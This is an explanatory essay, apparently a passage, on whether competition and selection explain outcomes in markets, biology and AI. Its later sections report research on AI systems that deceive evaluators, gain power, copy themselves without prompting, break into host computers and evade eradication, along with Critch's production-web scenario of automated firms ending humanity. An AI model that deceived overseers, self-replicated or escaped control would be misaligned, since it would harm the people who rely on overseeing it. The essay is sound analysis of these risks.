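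The last brake is coordination, by which Alexander means an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments can require filters, and students can shun classmates who cheat. Alexander considers coordination the only good reason for hope, but a fragile one. The people who run governments and schools compete for votes and jobs, so they can fall into traps of their own. A community that withdraws from the competition still faces outsiders who have not, and must spend more and more on defence, adopt the outsiders' methods or lose to them.

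Alexander expects technology to weaken all four limits on competition. Machines need no food or sleep. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves much faster than people can raise children, and so quickly use up any surplus. Robots would let the plantation run without workers, and better propaganda would let politicians win votes without serving voters. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could ignore any human agreement. Alexander's remedy is to build one that shares human values and suppresses all competition, but its developers would be competing to build it first.

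This forecast is the most speculative part of the argument. New technology creates ways to trade a value away, but it also produces cheaper filters and tests that detect the pesticide. Alexander grants that technology could greatly improve coordination but does not measure which effect is larger.

### When replacing a participant changes nothing

If the argument is right, one scrupulous competitor makes little difference. The AI researcher Andrew Critch generalizes this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of which participants carry out which steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. To keep one friend away from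 that restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade that friend alone. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for these processes better than the particular people or firms that fill them.

Such a process need not involve selection. The walk to the restaurant doesn't, and neither does Critch's example of two countries that deter each other with threats of total retaliation. If one country's detection system wrongly reports an attack, war follows whether a machine launches the weapons or an official does on standing orders. Critch suggests looking for a "control loop", something that brings the process back on course after a disturbance. In markets, the loop is competitive pressure, which eliminates slower ways of producing things.

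Critch's main illustration is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside supplies. Their software was trained on productive business practices, and nobody can say exactly what goals the companies now pursue. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so they have trouble showing a court that the companies have harmed them, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

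In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, but Critch wrote the endings, so they illustrate the concept without showing that a real economy would behave this way. They also illustrate a practical difference between ensuring that each company's software has good aims and reducing the pressure on all the companies. Critch considers both interventions valuable and probably necessary.

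The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition alone could not produce this ending. If each company's software served its shareholders, the company could automate, join the same trading network and invest as efficiently as any other, then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. Competition would influence how much the company produced, but not what its owners did with the wealth. If oxygen ran short, the software would work as hard to secure it as it had worked to build factories. Christiano argued that Critch had to assume the software was already pursuing the wrong goals to reach the disaster.

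Critch replied that how well software serves its owners is a matter of degree, and that competition pushes it to serve them less well. At first a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. Small errors also compound over many decisions. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, practically nothing would be left.

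The board meetings have the same role here as the filters on the lake, so much depends on how expensive they are. Christiano thought that protecting human values would reduce efficiency very little. Critch agreed about the long run but expected a serious handicap early on, while companies were racing to automate. If rivals grow at 5% a year, a handicap of two percentage points reduces the handicapped companies' share from half to 1% in 240 years, as in the earlier example. With a handicap of a hundredth of a percentage point, the same decline would take about 48,000 years, and almost anything else that happened in the meantime would matter more.

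### Institutions that no longer need people

Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that they meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ, developers base new ones on those that worked, and the more competitive ones spread. Companies and armed forces under pressure will tend to keep systems that take over human work, gain power, and deceive people when deception pays off. Those traits could then become common without any developer wanting them. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whatever their motives. Some critics reply that people decide which systems to copy and so could breed AI for good behaviour, much as they bred dogs from wolves.

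*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over society even if AI systems are not selfish and never seize power. Economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, authors and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, neglecting people will no longer harm an institution. Alexander's plantation with a coffee-picking machine is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to a whole society and add that losses of influence can reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws that people might have used to protect themselves. But people would still vote and own property for some time, so the argument also has to explain why they would not use those powers while they were still effective.

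### Why so much remains

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2019) checks Alexander's examples one by one against what happens in practice. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, even though Alexander's reasoning suggests they would have to. People rarely find poison in their coffee. Foragers never died out completely, most military budgets take up a reasonable share of the economy, and most people die of something other than cancer. A sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what it rewards, and that since much of value remains, competition must be imperfect.

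Perfect competition, as economists define it, requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information, free entry and no transport costs, and it forces the price down to the cost of making one more unit. Real firms usually have some margin above that, which they can spend on things that earn them nothing. Mowshowitz also suspects that when people do give up what they value, the sacrifice rarely makes them much more efficient, and that people make it so that others will see, but presents this as a claim that still needs support.

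The inference refutes the belief that competition must already have ruined everything, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline. The scrupulous firms in the table still have 28% of their industry after 50 years, and an observer who saw only that they still existed might conclude that they were safe. Figures from more than one date are needed to tell a slow decline from a stable mixture.

Alexander expects governments that compete for business to keep lowering taxes and loosening rules. Nintil cites studies of air pollution and environmental certification that found no such race to the bottom, along with some evidence of one in rules that protect employees. Competition may therefore produce a race to the bottom in one area of policy but not in another, even where the theory predicts it in both.

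Nintil also proposes a solution for the fish farmers: a contract that requires everyone to run a filter but takes effect only if all thousand sign. In Alexander's version, an owner called Mike stays out of the pact and earns $999 while the others pay for filters. Under the conditional contract, Mike's refusal would keep the agreement from taking effect, and he would earn nothing, like everyone else. Once all had signed, a court would fine anyone who switched off a filter, making it unprofitable to cheat.

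A stubborn owner could still demand money for signing. If each of the others paid *P* dollars a month, the holdout would earn 700 + 999*P* and the rest 700 − *P*. The total would still be $700,000, so the lake would stay clean, but the owners might argue for years about how to divide the money, and Nintil leaves this to the courts. The solution is a form of coordination, which Alexander had already named as a brake. It also depends on knowing who all the players are, and a company that opened a farm the following year would not have signed.

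Nintil claims more broadly that Alexander's conclusions fail if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. To test this on the fish farms, suppose "95% selfish" means that owners value a dollar to someone else at 5% of a dollar to themselves. Switching off a filter gains an owner $299 and costs the other 999 owners $999 in total, which the owner counts as about $50, so the owner still switches it off. Unselfishness alone would keep the filters on only if owners valued other people's dollars at no less than about 30% of their own.

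But even 5% concern for others makes a large difference to enforcement. Suppose a rule bans polluting, and someone has to report any neighbour who breaks it. A completely selfish owner would spend at most $1 on reporting, because the extra pollution costs each farm only that much. An owner who is 95% selfish would spend up to about $36, even after allowing for the neighbour's loss. A little concern for others may therefore be enough to keep a rule enforced, even when it is far too weak to stop owners from polluting without one.

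Trust between people who know each other can have a similar effect. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the arrangement, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. Nintil replies that somebody will tell their family over dinner that the rules are nonsense. The relatives agree, since they don't expect to kill each other, and the idea spreads through private conversations until the rules lapse. This works if informers are rare, but if they are common, the first few families might be killed before they can pass the idea on.

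Under selection, unselfish people make the most difference if new ones keep appearing. Suppose scrupulous firms still grow at 3% and the others at 5%, but each year one in every 200 of the faster-growing firms becomes scrupulous, perhaps because a new owner takes over, and none changes back. The scrupulous share then settles at about 26% instead of falling towards zero, because conversions offset the losses to competition.

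Neither critic extends this confidence to very powerful AI. Mowshowitz concedes that the reply fails against an artificial general intelligence or any similarly strong optimiser. Nintil treats superintelligence and self-copying digital minds as unsolved problems, but argues that people are mostly safe until those arrive.

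## The view that chance, history and poor copying limit what selection explains

Alchian's travellers and Alexander's rats are invented examples, so there is no doubt that selection produced the result. With a real firm or animal, people have to infer the cause from the survivors, and sceptics think they do this badly. The sceptics accept that selection happens. But luck, a by-product or a deliberate plan can leave the same survivors, and selection achieves little where successors copy successful variants inaccurately.

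### Coin-tossers and century-old firms

Alchian gave a good warning against seeing selection everywhere in his own paper, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, a game in which skill makes no difference. The first toss puts one player in each pair ahead, and the pair keeps playing until the two are level again.

Half of the million pairs stop after two tosses, because the second toss cancels the first. After that they drop out more and more slowly. The chance that a pair is still playing after 2*n* tosses is the number of ways to get exactly *n* heads, divided by the number of possible sequences:

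C(2*n*, *n*) / 2^(2*n*) ≈ 1/√(π*n*)

At one toss a second for eight hours every day, a pair makes 28,800 tosses a day, or about 10.5 million a year.

| Time played | Pairs left out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 day | about 4,700 |
| 1 year | 246 |
| 10 years | 78 |
| 100 years | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 8 |

Alchian quotes slightly higher figures, "a hundred-odd" pairs after ten years and "a dozen or so" after a thousand, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

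Pairs also become less likely to stop the longer they have played. A pair that has played for one year has a 29% chance of stopping during the next year, while a pair that has played for a hundred years has a 0.5% chance. This is because one player in each old pair has usually built up a lead of tens of thousands of tosses, which takes a very long time to lose, and not because the pair has learned anything. Similarly, a firm that had a few lucky years early on may have enough money in the bank to survive decades of ordinary management.

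Alchian concluded that a firm's age proves nothing until we know how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. If every firm has a 10% chance of failing each year regardless of its merits, about 27 in a million will survive for a hundred years. If the chance is 5%, about 5,900 will. So if a thousand in a million survived that long, luck could not explain so many at the 10% rate, but would produce even more at the 5% rate. Alchian suggested that the real world might have too few old firms to rule out chance.

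Leaving out the failures also distorts explanations of why the survivors lasted. Suppose a writer visits the 25 pairs still playing after a century and finds that 20 of them use a silver coin. If 80% of the original million pairs also used one, this is no evidence that silver helped pairs last. The writer could easily miss this, because the pairs that stopped have gone home and nobody interviews them. Similarly, a habit that old firms share is little evidence of why they survived unless it was less common among the firms that failed.

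### What firms pass on

Penrose's 1952 criticism of Alchian began with the source of competition. In Darwin's argument, organisms multiply faster than their numbers can grow, so some of them must die. But Penrose wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020), that "there is nothing in the reproductive processes of firms" to ensure that more appear than can survive. People start firms because they want to make money, so an economist who assumes that they act at random has removed the reason for firms to compete. Penrose added in a 1953 rejoinder that Alchian could not simply assume intense competition.

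This criticism weakens Alchian's argument less than Penrose thought, because selection can act even in a booming market and Alchian left out motives only as a first step. It is a bigger problem for Friedman's stronger claim. If nothing guarantees a steady supply of new rivals, an inefficient firm can survive for decades without anyone undercutting it.

Penrose also worried that talk of natural selection would make the growth of large firms seem inevitable, and so not a matter for public policy. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose cited John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a big business to a prize rose, which a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it. Such a claim may be true, but it needs evidence because it suits the firms that survive. Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics and told the economist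 Geoffrey Hodgson so.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions selection would need to produce the profit-maximising firms that Friedman assumed. According to Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, Winter mainly objected that Alchian had not separated actions from rules of action, and that selection would work too slowly to eliminate every firm that fell short of maximum profit.

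The distinction between actions and rules matters because a firm's success in the market this year depends on what it does, but it carries forward the rule that led it to do that. Suppose half the firms in a trade use a method that lets them grow by 10% a year, and the other half use one that gives no growth. If every firm keeps its method, the better one accounts for 72% of the trade after ten years and 95% after thirty. If each firm instead tosses a coin every January to choose its method, the better one stays at about half of the trade indefinitely. The firms using it still grow by 10% that year, but they are no more likely than the others to use it the next year.

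Most real cases lie in between, so the accuracy of copying matters. Suppose that firms keep their methods, but each year 5% of the business done with the better method slips back to the old one, perhaps because a new manager misunderstands it. If the better method starts below 45% of the trade, it never rises above that share. If more than about 9% slips back each year, the losses outweigh the method's advantage and it dies out, even though its users still grow faster than everyone else.

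Garcia Gojon uses a small model to test whether firms that survive also maximise profit. Two firms each use one of two inputs or both, and make one of two products or both. A firm that loses money is replaced by one that chooses at random, while a firm that at least breaks even never changes. The two firms reach the maximum possible profit in only about one case in six. In most other cases they settle on less profitable choices and stay there, because neither is losing money. Garcia Gojon presents this as a refutation of Alchian, but Alchian had warned against expecting maximum profits. The model also leaves out growth and imitation, the two processes that might have spread a better choice. It works better against Friedman, because it illustrates how little bankruptcy does by itself.

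Selection may also be too slow, or may reward the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and J. Richard Harrison in which competing organisations took a very long time to approach a stable mix. Weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, performance depends on skill and on luck that persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can end up favouring less skilled firms. These firms resemble Borel's oldest pairs, but their rivals may also be copying them.

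### Features that came along with something else

Even where selection has clearly operated, it may not have favoured the feature that people are trying to explain. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin made this argument against their fellow biologists in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The paper begins with St Mark's cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome on rounded arches always produces these spaces, whether or not anyone has a use for them. Artists filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them.

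*Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs, and a museum label suggested that they helped the animal to get up. Gould and Lewontin thought it quite likely that the animal used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, and an explanation has to account for why they shrank. Selection may have enlarged the head and hind legs, with the front legs shrinking as a side effect. The front legs would then be a correlated trait, one that changes because of its connection to another trait under selection. Based on the figures Gould and Lewontin cite from breeding experiments, selecting mice only for body size until their weight doubled would also make their brains about 27% heavier.

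Correlated traits can spread among firms too. If a firm with a wasteful head office prospers because its product is good, imitators who cannot tell which of the two mattered may well copy both.

Gould and Lewontin's main complaint was about standards of evidence. In one study, the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. In the first trial, the returning males attacked the model and their mates. In the later trials, they attacked the model less each time and almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash inferred that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But the males might have recognised the dummy from the first trial. Barash could have checked by showing the model to some males for the first time after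 the eggs were laid.

Another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model. The team then suggested that replacement mates were scarce in this species, so a male that drove his partner away might not find another. If an explanation would have fitted either result, the result that occurred does not support it.

An explanation of what a trait is for can fail when it includes a detail that can be checked. The philosopher Herbert Spencer once told the scientist Francis Galton that the ridges on fingertips must protect the openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton called the argument beautiful but pointed out that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

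History also limits what selection can explain. On windy, rocky coasts in the Bahamas, snails of the genus *Cerion* have repeatedly evolved white, thick, squat shells. They have at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of thickening it and three of making it squat, and all twelve combinations exist. Selection explains why the shells are white, thick and squat, but the combination found on each island probably depends on which changes happened to come first there.

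A useful variant does not always spread. A new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so about 98 out of 100 mutations with a 1% advantage disappear by chance. A variant that does spread may not help the population. Lewontin imagines a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, while the food supply still supports only the same number of adults. The mutation takes over, but the extra young die, and the population may shrink if those young attract a predator.

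*Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025) reports the biologist Michael Lynch's objections to recent theories in which selection constantly pushes organisms towards greater complexity. Lynch sees no evidence for such a push and plenty of evidence against it, and he accuses the theorists of confusing mutation with selection.

### When a benefit explains nothing

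Social scientists often explain a practice by its benefit to some group. Suppose that the day and night shifts at a factory dislike each other, so they never organise, and the owner pays lower wages as a result. An explanation of this kind would say that the rivalry exists *because* it benefits the owner. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* calls the general form of this reasoning "Merton's principle", after the sociologist Robert Merton. The principle is that benefits nobody intended or recognised can explain the practice that produces them.

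Elster accepted such explanations only under strict conditions. The practice must have an effect that benefits the group, the people whose actions produce the effect must not intend it, and the group must not recognise the connection. The last condition, which is the hardest to meet, is that the effect must keep the practice going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group. In the factory, the low wages would have to do something that keeps the shifts hostile. This could happen if the owner, richer than rivals whose workers are united, opens more factories and staffs them in the same way without knowing why this is profitable. Without such a link, the hostility may have begun over a football match and may benefit the owner only by chance.

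Elster's main target was Marxism. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he objected to Marx's theory that social arrangements arise and prosper because they help production to develop. Elster wanted an account of how individuals' choices bring this about, and found none in Marx. Hull (1997), in *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, likewise considers the mechanism the most important issue in such explanations.

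The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had defended Marx's theory, replied that people can have good evidence that a thing exists because of its effects without yet knowing the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to think that animals had certain features because those features were useful. Cohen was right that such evidence is possible. If rivalry between shifts appeared in factory after factory once it began to pay, and faded where it stopped paying, that pattern would be hard to attribute to chance. But someone would still have to find the mechanism to learn whether the owners were stirring up the rivalry on purpose.

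### Seeing a plan behind every bad result

People who suspect the owner of stirring up trouble may be making the opposite mistake. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", his name for the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted and planned it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intends. He wanted social scientists to explain the consequences that nobody foresaw.

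Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that hardly anyone believes the theory Popper attacked. Even people who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must think plots can fail. Pigden defends the more modest claim that conspiracies are often among the causes of events. A coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. Failed plots have consequences too. The 1991 attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev hastened the end of the Soviet Union.

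Pigden's best example is from 1727, when George II became king of Great Britain and hesitated in public over whom to appoint as chief minister. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by raising his Civil List, the grant that paid for the royal household, far above that of any earlier king. Someone near the king, probably Queen Caroline, may have planned the delay. Or the king may really have been undecided until someone noticed that the delay was raising his grant and advised him to keep quiet. He may also just have been slow. Lord Hervey, the courtier who described the episode, warned that historians often mistake accident for prudence. Pigden points out that Popper's argument doesn't favour any of these accounts, and that choosing between them means looking for letters, overheard conversations and signs that the queen cared about money.

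*Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* (2022) responds that Popper was not criticising belief in particular conspiracies. On that reading, the two positions are compatible. A bad result is not in itself evidence for a plan, as Popper argued, or against one, as Pigden argues.

Sometimes there really is a hidden plan, as in what Nozick called hidden-hand explanations. In a court case over *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, the lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested that the government had secretly let a friendly journalist publish an earlier book on the same scandal. The head of the civil service, Robert Armstrong, called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it. Pigden thinks it was probably true, because otherwise the government's lawyers must have been spectacularly incompetent. A letter approving the book would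 be better evidence, since lawyers are sometimes incompetent.

Claims about unintended results can be just as careless. Faust (2025), in *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, found that the phrase "unintended consequences" appeared in more than a thousand public statements in each of the US Congresses of 2007–2008 and 2009–2010, compared with fewer than a hundred per Congress up to the 1990s. Both parties used it, but Faust argues that it especially helped conservatives oppose reforms such as a higher minimum wage. The phrase often rests on a general belief that governments make markets worse, though it sounds like a neutral prediction. Faust accepts that some policies backfire, but judging whether a particular policy will do so requires evidence about that policy.

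### Telling selection from design and chance

Four questions help to separate the explanations.

| Question | Design | Selection | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a population of variants? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What do successors copy? | A plan or orders, if anything | The practices of those who did well | Winners and losers alike, if anyone |
| What happens when the payoff changes? | The planners soon adjust | The mix shifts as other variants gain | The practice does not follow the payoff |
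| Did anyone know why it paid? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The first question rules out selection for George II, since there was one king and one delay. Penrose and Winter raised the second about firms. The third is usually the most informative when records follow individuals, but it can mislead when the practice is a by-product. For example, a wasteful head office will spread or shrink with the success of the product that pays for it, whatever the office itself costs. On the fourth question, design requires a planner who knows what the plan is for and has the power to act on that knowledge.

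These answers rarely settle the matter, but they can change how likely each explanation is. Suppose an investigator looking into the sales firm initially gives design a probability of 30%, selection 50% and chance 20%. The investigator then learns from staff records that individual sellers hardly changed their pitch after the commission came in, while the exaggerators' share of the staff rose steadily through hiring and promotion. The investigator judges that such records would turn up 10% of the time under design, because managers with a plan would probably have told the existing staff to change. The figures are 60% under selection and 10% under chance. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.03, 0.30 and 0.02. Dividing each by their total, 0.35, gives about 9% for design, 86% for selection and 6% for chance.

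These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the conclusion depends partly on the starting probabilities. Someone who began 80% sure of design, with 15% for selection and 5% for chance, would still give design 46% after seeing the same records. Some evidence that feels persuasive also doesn't help distinguish design from selection. If the misleading pitch turns out to be very profitable, the odds between the two don't change, because we would expect that under either explanation.

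A single document could reverse the result. Suppose the investigator then finds a memo ordering staff to mislead customers, and judges that such a memo would turn up half the time under design but only 1% of the time under selection or chance. The probability of design rises from 9% to about 82%. However, this calculation treats the explanations as exclusive, and they can combine. They did when someone noticed that the king's hesitation was working and prolonged it. Similarly, managers might write such a memo only after the exaggerators had taken over the department.

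Defenders of selection can meet many of the sceptics' demands. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) answer the question of what firms copy by treating habits and routines as the things that spread, with firms as their carriers. Researchers can then look for a routine in training manuals, or in the new firms that former employees start, and check how accurately it was copied. This lets them measure Winter's distinction between actions and rules.

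Gould and Lewontin also left room for selection, and the check they proposed on the bluebirds would test a claim about it. *A Tale of Two Classics* recommends starting with the hypothesis that a trait is an adaptation, then testing it while keeping other explanations open. It adds that Gould and Lewontin's account of careless reasoning fairly describes Friedman's. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) goes further, defending the alleged defects as essential features of any research programme built on a theory like natural selection. That defence may justify looking for a second adaptive explanation when the first fails, but not believing the second before it has predicted something the first did not.

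Experimenters can restart a population from the same ancestor to see which results recur, as biologists have done with bacteria. They can also run a neutral control in which success doesn't affect who gets copied, as in a recent market of language-model agents. A historian of the sales firm has only one course of events to study, and would need a list of everyone the firm ever hired, including the people who left.

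## The view that whoever sets the criterion decides the outcome

Although nobody at the sales firm chose to mislead customers, someone chose to pay for each sale and ignore complaints. If the firm had paid for repeat business, the cautious sellers would have earned more, stayed longer and trained the newcomers. People who stress this point hold that selection moves a population towards whatever helps its members survive or be copied, so anyone who controls the copying can steer the population.

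Dog breeding is the usual example. Breeders of pets let gentle, obedient dogs have puppies, and they either kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from mating. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces meek animals. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs used the same method and got pit bulls.

This reasoning can fail, as Alexander's example of a clothing manufacturer shows. The manufacturer controls everything in the factory but loses customers by paying better wages. Whoever controls the copying therefore decides the outcome only if they can also change what is rewarded without losing their position to a rival.

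### More and less Darwinian processes

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum that populations can meet to very different degrees. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how accurately offspring inherit their parents' features. Another is whether a small change in an organism usually makes a small change in its success, so that improvements can build up gradually. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features, which would be zero for Borel's coin-tossers.

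Rabbits score high on all three. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and shrink but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without variation and therefore spread without evolving.

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* applies this framework to AI. For them, the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can partly predict what a change to an AI system will do, so new versions often differ from old ones in large, planned steps. Companies also borrow freely from each other, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. Above all, people decide which systems to train, release and copy.

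Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated and will stay so unless they begin to copy themselves without supervision.

They direct this argument at Hendrycks, who expects competition to make AI systems selfish. They think he starts from Lewontin's minimal conditions but draws a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind. For many purposes, biologists can ignore whether it is. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, called artificial selection "just one type of natural selection". But anyone predicting which traits will spread has to know who or what does the selecting, because aggression may help a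 wild animal survive but get a pet killed.

The argument shows that undergoing selection doesn't necessarily make AI systems selfish, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show the systems will be safe. For example, an army that bred AI systems to kill would have domesticated them in this sense.

### Breeders who compete

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can produce results that none of them intended, but argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. They cite aviation, where airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and a disaster can ruin an airline. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, security failures came to light that led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer,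 although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode its standards.

These cases show that a competitive market can reward safety, but both had conditions that favored it. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually find the cause. Alexander's coffee drinkers could not punish the plantation because nobody traced their illness to the pesticide. Aviation and nuclear power also had strict regulators, so their record is better evidence for setting the criterion deliberately than for leaving it to the market.

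Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI differs. It has so many uses that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and its own engineers do not fully understand how it works. On the second point, they point out that breeders worked for centuries without knowing anything about genes. But controlling reproduction gave those breeders whatever was tied to the trait they selected, as well as the trait itself. Some potato varieties, for example, turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

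Dog breeders can count on puppies resembling their parents, but Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, does not assume such a resemblance. In this model, people decide how much computing power each AI program receives for producing successors, while the programs design the successors. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always worse than the program that designed it, people have no better option to select, and performance on their criterion can fall towards zero.

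Harris proves that if performance has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, performance climbs to the highest level within reach. Even then, selection favors what people reward, which may not be what they want. If programs gain by deceiving their evaluators as well as by being capable, both traits evolve. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computing tasks instead of relying on human judgment.

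### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026 this disagreement appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criterion and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a contained digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there even though nobody rewarded parasitism.

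Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary that condensed an earlier essay. Both sides agree that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and that nobody should release self-copying AI agents into the world. They disagree about how close current methods come to uncontrolled evolution, whether breeding for intelligence weakens the breeders' control, how much harm an escape would do, and what people should do until these questions are settled.

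The Darwin Gödel Machine is a test case for the first disagreement. It takes a coding program from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests it, and keeps it if it works and does something interesting. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which programs have successors. Boudry is right about the published design, however inventive the variants are.

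Models that anyone can download are a harder case. Müller and colleagues point out that users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify these models, so a company may select for docility while a platform later selects for whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry compares this to the many farmers who separately bred medieval crops. The models still have breeders, and because those breeders want different things, they are less likely to produce a single dangerous type.

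That reassurance fails if the breeders all compete for the same reward. A thousand platforms that make money from attention could all breed AI systems to capture it, much as a thousand fish farmers all switched off their filters. Boudry compares the resulting harm to that of cigarettes and blames people's desire for profit, not blind evolution. But a platform can intend to hold people's attention without intending that most AI systems flatter their users. Human selection rules out selfish AI that nobody bred, but many other unintended outcomes remain possible.

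The two sides are partly addressing different questions about control. Cattle breeders selected for milk, which does not help a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which "may erode control", according to a figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry objects that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control, because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. His objection is about what a system is disposed to do, while Müller and colleagues worry about what it would be able to do. Skill at writing code and finding security flaws would help a system escape its computer, unlike skill at chess.

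Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour. But a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, whereas a misjudged system can have many copies. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of showing no failure, but a million uses would produce about a hundred failures.

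The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into host computers to do so. Müller and colleagues do not call this evolution. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to stay out of reach, vary and compete for many generations. But copying was one of the missing conditions, and an argument that rests on human control of reproduction is weaker once systems can reproduce without it.

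Predictions about what would follow an escape are largely guesswork. Domesticated organisms often do poorly in the wild, yet many have established themselves there, as the review *Getting Back to Nature* points out. Both sides expect that efforts to wipe out escaped AI would favour the copies best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry predicts a long arms race with no outright winner, because defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But Boudry and Friederich had described most computer viruses as copying themselves without variation, so success against them is weak evidence of how defenders would fare against opponents that evolve.

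Müller and colleagues argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since that range includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people, such as those who died from air pollution because fear of radiation kept coal plants running. The disagreement is therefore partly about values, and better evidence on AI would not fully settle it.

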